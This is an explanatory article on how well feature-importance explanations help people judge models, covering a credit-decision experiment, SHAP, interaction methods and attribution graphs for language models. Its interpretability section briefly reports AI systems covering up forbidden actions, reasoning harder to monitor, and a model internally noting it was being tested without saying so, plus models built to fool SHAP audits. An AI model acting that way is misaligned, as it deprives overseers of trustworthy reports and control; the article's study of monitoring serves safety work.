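- **Feeling informed.** Readers report that an explanation is clear or sufficient, or that it makes them more confident.
- **Predicting the model.** Readers can work out what the model will do, such as which change would get an applicant approved.
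- **Deciding better.** Readers accept more of a model's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones, or make better estimates of their own.

In a large experiment on credit decisions, explanations that named the important features improved the first two outcomes and made the third worse.

### 8,860 people judge credit decisions

In February 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates lenders, published an experiment on explanations of credit decisions. The research note gives its authors' views, not official policy. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them all to judge the same five credit card applications. For each one, participants saw the applicant's profile, which they had to assume was true, and a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They knew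 the lender's algorithm could make mistakes. They could accept or challenge each decision and earned money for correct answers.

The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers built from real credit files to predict missed payments. It made one correct approval, one correct refusal and three wrong refusals:

- **Wrong input data.** The lender's message listed a debt collection account against the applicant, but the profile showed none.
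- **Over-reliance on one feature.** The tree refused someone with an income of £180,000 because of a single debt collection account and considered nothing else.
- **Failure to consider a relevant feature.** The tree refused someone with an income of £280,000 because of a late payment and heavy use of credit, without considering income.

Participants could find the data error by comparing the message with the profile. The other two errors were flaws in the tree's logic, and noticing them took judgement about who is likely to repay.

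The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation:

- The **data list** showed all six items that the lender held, whether or not the tree used them, with the average for past applicants and the source of each item.
- The **features explanation** showed only the items that the tree used for this applicant, how important each was, and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
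- The **combined explanation** added averages and sources to the features explanation.
- The **combined explanation with rule** also stated the tree's rule, such as refusing anyone with a recent debt collection account.

The features explanation was the closest of the four to a list of importance scores, although it used phrases such as "most important" instead of numbers. Every group received an explanation. The researchers used the data list as the control because it was the only explanation that did not describe how the algorithm treated each feature.

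| | Data list | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the wrong input data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged the over-reliance | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
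| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

At least 93% of every group accepted the two correct decisions. On the flawed refusals, people who saw the important features predicted the algorithm better and felt better informed, but they were less likely to notice that its logic was flawed. Adding the rule to the combined explanation cut detection of over-reliance by another 12 percentage points.

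The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how confident people would feel about disagreeing with a decision if they thought it was wrong. The confidence figures therefore measure people's willingness to object, not belief in their own accuracy. The features explanation made people slightly more willing to object to a decision they thought was wrong, but less likely to recognise a wrong decision when the logic was at fault.

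### Why the data list helped with one error and hurt with another

One of Belton and colleagues' two hypotheses is that simple errors are easier to spot when there is less to read. In the case with wrong data, the features explanation's only row contained the mistake. In the data list, the same mistake was one row out of six, and fewer people noticed it.

The other hypothesis is that a description of the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed that logic, and not whether the logic makes sense. The applicant with an income of £180,000 had one debt collection account, which the features explanation listed as the most important item and as having lowered the chance of approval. Someone who compared the explanation with the profile would find that they matched. The effect of adding the rule supports this hypothesis, since a rule makes this check even easier.

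The layout may also explain the second result. The data list put the income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166, so readers could see at once that the applicant was unusually well off. The other explanations left out income because the tree had not used it, so readers had to find it in the profile. None of the four explanations listed all the data and marked the items that the tree ignored. A lender could test such a version, which might make both kinds of error easier to find.

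Counting only the challenges that gave the correct reason widens the differences between the groups. The reason matters because the lender told applicants it would reconsider only if they gave a valid one. Among people who rightly challenged the wrong data, 69% of those with the data list and 80% of those with the features explanation chose the correct reason. Multiplying by the shares who challenged shows that 63% and 75% of all participants in those groups both challenged the decision and chose the correct reason. For the refusal that ignored income, the same calculation gives 31% with the data list and 16% with the features explanation.

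The overall ranking also depends on the mix of errors. Two of the three wrong refusals had flawed logic, so the average favours the data list. If most wrong refusals in practice come from errors in people's files, the features explanation could do slightly better.

Participants could also have passed the test of judgement rather easily for the wrong reason, by challenging every refusal of a high earner. Both applicants whom the tree refused because of flawed logic had very high incomes, while the applicant it correctly refused earned £21,117, had four debt collection accounts and was using 96% of their credit limit. The experiment included no high earner whom the lender was right to refuse, so it cannot show whether the data list also leads people to challenge sound decisions.

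### Clinicians and wrong predictions

People often follow a wrong suggestion even when it comes with no explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

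An explanation might help if it showed that a prediction was based on something irrelevant. Sarah Jabbour and her co-workers tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in December 2023. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without explanations. Each worked through nine cases. Two had no AI input, to measure how well the clinicians did unaided, and AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) describes six with predictions.

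Clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from a model with a systematic bias. The standard model made them more accurate and the biased one less accurate, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that the explanations, which marked parts of an image, did not meaningfully offset the harm from the biased model. To benefit from such an explanation, a clinician has to recognise that the marked area is a poor basis for the diagnosis, and then trust that conclusion over the prediction.

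Explanations may also add little when the predictions are good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from practice, because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

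Clinicians nevertheless like explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, they saw importance scores, counterfactuals and rules for a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. All three increased their trust in the model and their sense of understanding it. These results measure how informed the clinicians felt, and the studies of diagnosis show why they can't be used as a substitute for measuring accuracy.

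### Fraud analysts and SHAP charts

The study closest to a bank reviewer's daily work comes from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases covered fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Reviewers saw only the model's score for some cases, and for others they also saw a bar chart of SHAP scores and a short list of reasons in words. They did not know which of eight versions of SHAP they were seeing. The versions differ in how they fill in features treated as unknown.

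None of the eight versions made reviewers reliably more accurate. Compared with having no explanation, the odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no change. If reviewers get 80% of cases right without an explanation, these ratios correspond to 75% and 83%. The margins of error are wide. For the best version, they run from about 77% to 87%, so the study does not rule out a useful improvement.

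Reviewers were generally more confident when they saw explanations. With conditional SHAP, the odds that a reviewer reported a higher level of confidence were 1.58 times the odds without an explanation. The ratio was about 1.5 for two other versions and 1.02, or almost no effect, for a fourth. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations "consistently" raised confidence, which is too strong for the fourth version, though no version lowered it.

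Researchers also checked whether common technical measures of a good explanation predicted what reviewers thought of it. None of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. One measure, sparsity, is high when a few features receive most of the attribution. Reviewers were less confident with sparse explanations, although researchers often assume these are easier to use. A developer who picks the version of SHAP with the best technical results therefore can't be sure that it will help the people who read its explanations.

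*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Sérgio Jesus and others, which found that people with LIME or SHAP explanations were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data. Jesus also co-wrote the newer study, which found that the explanations did not improve accuracy but did not confirm that they reduce it.

An explanation can change how much people rely on a model without changing their accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a reviewer accepts 90% of its correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. The reviewer gets 72 + 10 = 82 cases right. If an explanation raises these acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, the reviewer still gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right, but catches 6 of the model's 20 errors instead of 10.

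This shift is called over-reliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) recounts the best-known evidence for it, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and others with more than 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong. The FCA experiment's results were consistent with this when the logic was flawed. When the data was wrong, however, the features explanation made people slightly more likely to challenge the refusal.

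### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

Machine-learning experts might do better because they know what the scores mean. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) tested this with 119 practitioners, registering their hypotheses in advance. All participants answered the same questions about a dataset and a model. The control group had an ordinary programming notebook without built-in explanations. Two groups had static plots, either from SHAP or from a readable model made of one curve per feature. Another two had interactive tools from Microsoft and Google.

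People with static plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. The groups with interactive tools, which the researchers had hoped would make people think harder, also gave less accurate answers and found the work more demanding.

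In one example, a model predicts that a first-class passenger aged 37 survived the sinking of the Titanic, and the reader has to choose a change that would reverse the prediction. Cutting the fare from $52.55 to $10 reverses it. Raising the age to 70 seems reasonable, because older passengers were less likely to survive, but it does not reverse the prediction for someone in first class. The effect of age depends on the class of ticket, and a curve that averages over all passengers hides this interaction. A practitioner with a notebook could change the age, run the model and see that the prediction stays the same.

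In an exploratory analysis, practitioners who knew more about machine learning or explanation tools were no less likely to make the mistake of settling for a plausible answer. Those who gave accurate answers tended to be less confident and more sceptical. This doesn't show that scepticism made them accurate, since looking more carefully may lead to both accuracy and doubt.

The result fits earlier research. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used SHAP and a readable model to look for common problems in data and models. Many trusted the tools too much, and some took the mere existence of an explanation as a sign that the model was accurate. That study had no group without explanations, which the later experiment added. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed and interviewed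 23 data scientists. Novices explored the tools out of curiosity, while experts used them efficiently and cautiously. Experts may therefore be more careful, but the study did not measure whether they reached better conclusions.

### Judging whether a model is fair

In one series of studies, explanations helped people notice bias in models. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed loan decisions by biased models to 818 people without expertise in machine learning. They compared six kinds of plot, including two from SHAP, one from LIME and one that displays anchors. Participants answered questions about what the model would decide and which features pushed it towards yes or no. They also rated how biased the model seemed and how much they trusted it.

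People who understood a model better trusted it less, mostly because they saw more bias in it. Lower trust was the right response, since the models were biased. Plots that stated each feature's contribution explicitly made people perceive slightly more bias than plots that left it implicit (0.22 standard deviations).

Kaufman and colleagues then changed the models and the plots separately. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Redesigning the plot to make the bias less noticeable raised trust by 0.19 standard deviations, although the model was just as biased and people understood it almost as well. A lender could therefore gain nearly half as much trust by redesigning the plot as by making the model fairer.

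The plots can only reveal bias that is visible in a list of features. A reader could fully understand a plot of the flag model from the section on discrimination and still miss the gap between the groups, which is obvious from the approval rates.

Belton and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results on whether explanations change how fair people think a model is. In an experiment by Jonathan Dodge and others with 160 participants, the type of explanation affected how fair a model seemed. Reuben Binns and others found that the type of explanation mattered less than the situation in which the model was used. Kaufman and colleagues support the first finding and explain it by saying that some plots make bias easier to see.

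### When explanations help

People can also do better than the model whose explanations they read. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model that had seen too little training data. It made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. Everyone saw its predictions and a curve for each feature. The model was badly wrong on half of the 16 practice cases, and participants learned the true number of rentals after each case. They then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback, for a bonus of up to £8.

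On average, the model was off by 121 rentals and the participants by 99. They answered 48% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, where guessing would give 20%. When asked where the model made large errors, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Some participants could ask a chatbot about the curves and the others had a fixed set of written answers, but the two groups did equally well.

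Everyone in this study had the curves, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from them. People know that few cyclists go out in a gale, and the practice cases showed them how far off the model could be. They were wrong two-thirds of the time about where the model made errors but still made better predictions, which suggests that much of the improvement came from general knowledge.

Several conditions of that study nevertheless helped the participants. They knew something relevant that the model had not learned, they expected errors, and they had practised on cases with known outcomes. The curves also covered each feature's whole range, so an odd shape could stand out, as it did for some people in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. A refused applicant who sees only a single list of scores has almost none of these advantages.

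The benefit of an explanation also depends on how well people do the task without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments, one on spotting deception in text and the other on judging whether a text is positive or negative. In the deception experiment, the explanations included LIME heat maps, similar examples, and heat maps that highlighted words at random. Explanations could add much more to participants' unaided performance in one task than in the other. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

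In the FCA's credit experiment, the features explanation worked best when it pointed to one number that applicants could compare with their own records. It worked badly when the problem was something the algorithm had left out, because the explanation left it out too. Measuring satisfaction would not have revealed this difference, since more than 90% of people in every group called the information helpful. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites research in which people found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

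## Partial explanations of large language models

The credit models in the FinRegLab study had up to 652 features, and each feature meant the same thing for every applicant. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text. Its input is whatever text a user supplies, often thousands of words long. The fortieth word might be "not" in one text and "income" in the next, so a partial dependence curve for that position would be meaningless. Importance scores for language models are therefore usually local.

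### Scoring words by hiding them

To score a word, an analyst replaces it with a marker for missing text, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. The same method works for sentences and whole documents. If the model classifies texts, the output is its score for one class. If it writes answers, the analyst measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the altered text. That likelihood can fall even when the model would give the same answer in different words, so a change in wording can be mistaken for a change in the answer.

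Hiding one passage at a time also underrates repeated information. If a document mentions a bankruptcy twice, hiding either mention alone may not change the model's output, so both score zero. SHAP would give each mention half the credit.

SHAP's averaging does not help with negation, however. Suppose a model scores how positive a phrase is. It gives 2 to "good", −2 to "not good", and 0 to "not" alone and to a blank. "Good" adds 2 if it is revealed first and subtracts 2 if "not" is already there, so its SHAP score is 0. "Not" scores −2, although it has no effect by itself. Neither score shows that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

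*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one by one give both "never" and "fails" a positive score. Those scores are reasonable for this sentence, which turns negative when "never" is hidden, but someone reading them might conclude that the model treats "fails" as praise.

Words often depend on each other like this, and a question about a long document may require facts from several passages. A 400-word review has 79,800 pairs of words and more than 10 million triples. The interaction measures described earlier for tabular models become impractical at this size. Kang and colleagues put the limit of existing methods at about 20 features.

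### Searching for the few interactions that matter

SPEX (Spectral Explainer) gets around this by assuming that only a few of the possible interactions matter, a property called sparsity. It writes the model's output as a sum over groups of words:

$$f(S)=\sum_{T}(-1)^{|T\cap S|}\,F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of visible words, $T$ is any group of words, and $F(T)$ is a coefficient that measures how much the group matters. Each coefficient is added if an even number of the group's words are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. For "not good", the coefficient is 1 for "not", −1 for the pair, and zero for "good" and the empty group. When both words are visible, the coefficient for "not" is subtracted and the one for the pair is added, which gives the correct output of −2.

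A long text has far too many coefficients to calculate one by one. SPEX finds the large ones with a method from telecommunications:

1. Choose which words to hide in each run so that the coefficients fall into a few hundred bins. The outputs reveal the total in each bin but not the individual coefficients. If few groups matter, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with a chosen set of words switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. A bin's total keeps its size, but its sign flips if the important group contains an odd number of the switched words.
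3. Work out from the pattern of flips which words the group contains. An error-correcting code, of the kind that repairs garbled messages, allows for some wrong signs.
4. Subtract the groups found so far from the other bins and search again.

A text of 100 words has about 79 million groups of up to five words, but SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one answer. With the same settings, a text ten times as long needs only about 50% more runs. Still, 20,000 runs of a large model is a lot of computation for one explanation.

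In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs by a factor of ten by making a second assumption, that important interactions are hierarchical. This means that if three words matter as a group, smaller groups of the same words usually matter too. They checked this on examples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one member from an important group, the remaining group was also important more than 80% of the time.

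Like the method of Thies and colleagues described earlier, ProxySPEX trains boosted decision trees to imitate the model and extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse when interactions are not hierarchical. The second two-flag model from earlier has such an interaction. Neither flag has an effect by itself, so when a tree adds one split at a time, a first split on either flag doesn't improve its fit.

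### Accuracy against plain word scores

Both papers use $R^2$ to measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are hidden. $R^2$ is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average output. The "not good" example shows how a list of separate word scores can predict the output badly. The middle column gives the most accurate predictions possible without an interaction.

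| Visible words | Model's output | Best separate scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "good" | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "not" | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| "not good" | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| $R^2$ | – | 0.5 | 0 |

Completeness requires the SHAP scores plus the output for a blank input to equal the output for the full phrase exactly, so the error can't be spread across all four cases. Adding the interaction term would raise $R^2$ to 1.

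Kang and colleagues report that SPEX predicted outputs up to 20% better than separate word scores on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. The models they used were small enough to run many thousands of times. Butler and colleagues found that ProxySPEX had an advantage of roughly 15% to 25% over LASSO, which fits one weight per word and sets many of the weights to zero. They note that SHAP does much worse than LASSO on this test, with an $R^2$ below zero.

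SPEX needs its full number of runs to do well. In one test, Butler and colleagues gave each method about 5,300 runs for a text of 100 parts and used it to pick the parts whose removal would change the output most. ProxySPEX beat LASSO on all four datasets, but SPEX beat LASSO only on film reviews. A developer limited to a few thousand runs may therefore be better off with plain scores, such as LASSO's, than with SPEX.

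The $R^2$ figures also measure accuracy on unusual texts. Hiding each word of a 400-word review with a probability of one half nearly always removes between 180 and 220 words, and people don't normally give models reviews with half the words missing. Combinations of many parts are especially easy to miss. If an answer depends on ten sentences together, all ten are visible in only about one run in 1,000. An explanation could leave out this combination and lose little measured accuracy, provided other sentences also affect the output. The removal test is more relevant to the original text when it hides only a few parts.

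Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human judgement on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one text of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction that SPEX found was between exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations list the sentences without showing how they combine, which is what SPEX reports. The match therefore supports the choice of sentences but not the form of the interaction, and it supports the choice only if the model used the same evidence as a person would.

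Interactions between words can nevertheless suggest a cause that separate scores would not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, a changed version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people and pulling a lever would only risk straining a muscle. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most harmful scores. SPEX found that both occurrences interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever". This combination is typical of the original puzzle, so the model may have been answering the version in its training data. Replacing the trolley with another vehicle would be a simple way to test that.

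### Attribution graphs

Even a perfect list of the words and interactions that matter describes only how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Hiding words in the prompt could show that "Dallas" and "capital" matter together, but not whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

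Asking a language model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out, because its explanation is just another output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from a target answer and invented an intermediate result that would lead to it. They found this with attribution graphs, which partially trace the steps between a prompt and a response.

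A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the model's neurons, with 30 million units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They call these units "features", but the units are parts of the model's internal activity, not inputs. In an attribution graph, each node is an active unit, such as one for Texas, and each edge is the causal influence of one node on another. The researchers remove nodes and edges that contribute little, then group related nodes by hand.

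In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one path leads from Dallas to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together lead to Austin. Another path leads directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model appears to use both reasoning and a shortcut. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas units in the original model and activated units for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than the graph alone because it comes from the original model rather than the replacement.

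The graphs leave out a good deal:

- **What the replacement fails to reproduce.** The researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the model. These nodes show how much is missing, but nobody can interpret them.
- **Attention.** Attention layers determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. The graphs take this as given, so they can trace information from "Dallas" to the answer without explaining why the model drew on that word.
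- **Small contributions and fine detail.** Pruning removes weak influences, and grouping by hand depends on the researchers' judgement.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". They say this is hard to quantify, and the prompts were not a random sample. Even in the successful cases, which the paper presents, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so the estimate does not mean that the researchers understood a quarter of the model.

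A graph is therefore better at showing that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and an audit would detect it 25% of the time, with no false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise warn that their method would be quite likely to miss the computation that matters for safety, and that finding no problem should change an auditor's mind only a little.

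### From complete accounts to tools for safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at levels of abstraction other than individual components.

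One reason is that people may soon learn less from reading what models write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory.

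A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Some researchers still hope for fuller explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He believes that most neurons can now be understood directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers could study the original network instead of a replacement and would no longer need error nodes. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and even if researchers knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how billions of them combine.

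Lindsey considers tools that translate internal activity into text more tractable than a complete account. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool from Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the second tries to recover the numbers from it. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery.

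The descriptions became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods.

The confirmation matters because training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true. If the numbers can be recovered accurately from it, a description carries information about them, though some of its plausible details may still be wrong. Even a correct description does not show that the model used this information in its answer. Researchers have to test that by changing the internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes, as they did with Texas and California.

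Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors it runs on its deployed models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alert can give investigators something specific to check, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a model is behaving well.

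## Which explanation serves which purpose, and what the law requires

An alert from a model monitor, a SHAP chart in a bank's validation file and a letter to a refused applicant are all explanations, but people use them to answer different questions. Several researchers argue that judging an explanation requires first stating the question it should answer. Courts and lawmakers face the same problem, because a right to an explanation means little until someone decides what people should be able to do with it.

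### Explanations as statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations with the summary figures that statisticians use. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and SHAP reduces a complicated model to one number per feature. In their framework, an explanation of a single case is a rule

$$F(f,\mathcal D,x)\in\mathbb R^k$$

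that takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $\mathcal D$ and a case $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. SHAP, LIME, gradients and the closest counterfactual all fit this definition. So do error rates and fairness measures, which nobody calls explanations. The mathematical form therefore doesn't make something an explanation. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it makes an everyday idea precise and the link between the two is clear.

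People misread even statistics that have a clear interpretation. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if there is no real effect, but many people take it for the probability that there is no effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. Their test gives a positive result for 80% of the drugs that work and for 5% of the others. They get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive results are wrong, although someone who misread the p-value would expect only 5% to be.

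Bordt and colleagues think importance scores are in a worse position than p-values. Counterfactuals have a clear interpretation, since they show what would have to change for the model to give a different result. Attribution methods are all attempts to define an important feature precisely, but they give different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, the definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s turned out to be equivalent, which was a good reason to think they had captured the idea.

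Methods can disagree and still be meaningful, just as the mean and the median can differ and both be useful. The refused applicant's −4 for income has an exact meaning. It is the average change in the expected score when income becomes known, but hardly any applicant wants to know this.

Defenders of SHAP can also point to the proof that only Shapley's formula has certain desirable properties. Bordt and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle, but it persuades only people who want those properties. One of them is additivity, which requires a feature's scores in two games to add up to its score in the combined game. Kumar and colleagues cite a game theory textbook that calls this condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

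### Three things people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues assess Shapley values against three purposes of explanation that Selbst and Barocas distinguished in 2018. People may want an explanation simply because they are owed a reason for a decision that went against them, because they want to know how to get a different result, or because they want to judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

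On the first purpose, research in psychology and philosophy suggests that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it. SHAP instead compares the prediction with the average prediction, which may be a result that nobody gets. In the second two-flag model, the average risk is 0.5, but every applicant's risk is either 0.9 or 0.1.

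People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. People asked to explain the long wings prefer to name the temperature, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values divide the credit among all three causes. The result is less bad than they suggest, because the temperature still gets the most credit. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives outside the temperatures that produce long wings, the temperature gets two-thirds of the credit and each mutation gets one-sixth. But the mutations get some credit even though losing either one alone would not shorten the wings.

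On the second purpose, they object that a positive score doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. In their example, a person's feature has a positive score but is already at its best possible value, so any change would lower the output. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues makes this objection general.

On the third purpose, they describe fieldwork by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson with a corporate data science team. Managers decided that a model was useful because some of its top features matched what they already believed about the business. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models don't process data the way people do. If people reason this way, a list of top features can raise their confidence in a model but not lower it.

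Kumar and colleagues accept the scores in narrow settings where their meaning is clear, such as a sum of independent features, and agree that the scores can help to start an investigation. But a developer usually has a more specific question, such as whether someone made an error in processing a feature, or whether the model would be more accurate without it.

### Explaining to justify and explaining to question

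Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, divide the field into two cultures, blue and red, named after the defending and attacking teams in computer security. Blue explanations are for customers and patients. They serve trust, ethics and legal compliance, and should be simple. Red explanations are for developers and researchers who want to find faults in a model or learn from it. They can be complicated but must describe the model faithfully.

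Biecek and Samek argue that researchers have neglected the red kind of explanation, which helps specialists find errors in models. Recent reviews of the field mostly discuss trust and users' rights, and journal and conference reviewers often ask for studies with lay users even when a method is meant only for specialists. Biecek and Samek think this slows work on tools for finding errors. They also argue that no single method will be best, because different methods measure different things.

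The distinction explains some disputes about SHAP, since a chart that is too hard for a customer may still be useful to an engineer. But someone contesting a decision doesn't fit neatly into either group. They need an explanation simple enough to understand and faithful enough to expose a fault, but the lender writing it would usually prefer to justify the decision. Biecek and Samek acknowledge that some uses fall between the two cultures.

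### Five purposes and a direct test for each

| Purpose | Question | What importance scores add | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Does the model rely on something it shouldn't? | A list of suspicious features | Change or remove the feature, run the model again and compare accuracy |
| Discrimination audit | Do results differ between groups, and is there a good reason? | A short list of features that account for a gap | Compare approval and error rates, then look for a fairer model of similar accuracy |
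| Recourse | What change would get me approved? | Features worth trying | Run the model on changed inputs |
| Contestation | Was this decision wrong? | A hint about which facts to check | Correct the file and run the model again; compare predictions with outcomes for similar people |
| Scientific inference | Does this factor affect the outcome in the real world? | Hypotheses | Run an experiment, or a study designed to separate cause from correlation |

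Scores are most useful when the reader can test what they suggest. A developer who suspects from the scores that a classifier relies on message headers can delete the headers and measure what happens to accuracy. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer has lost only an afternoon.

Feature-importance scores are least safe to rely on when the person being checked produces them. Kumar and colleagues describe how Dylan Slack and others built models that discriminated against real applicants but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of values that Kernel SHAP generates. The scores made these models look fair. An auditor who compared the approval rates of real applicants would have seen the discrimination.

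A lender can also change the scores without changing the model. In the flag model from the section on discrimination, the flag scores +0.4 for an applicant who has it. If the file contains a second item that always matches the flag, and the auditor adds it to the list, conditional SHAP gives each +0.2, but the approval rates stay the same.

For recourse, running the model on changed inputs shows exactly what it would output, but an applicant who acts to change one input may change others too. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs, for example, may also have to move house, which resets their time at address. For scientific inference, even a perfect description of the model isn't enough, because the model may have learned a correlation that disappears when someone intervenes.

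Most of these tests require access to the model, other people's records, or both. Developers and supervisors can get this access, but a refused applicant normally can't. What the applicant learns depends on what the law makes the lender disclose.

### The EU Court of Justice on a refused phone contract

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, explained what this means in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

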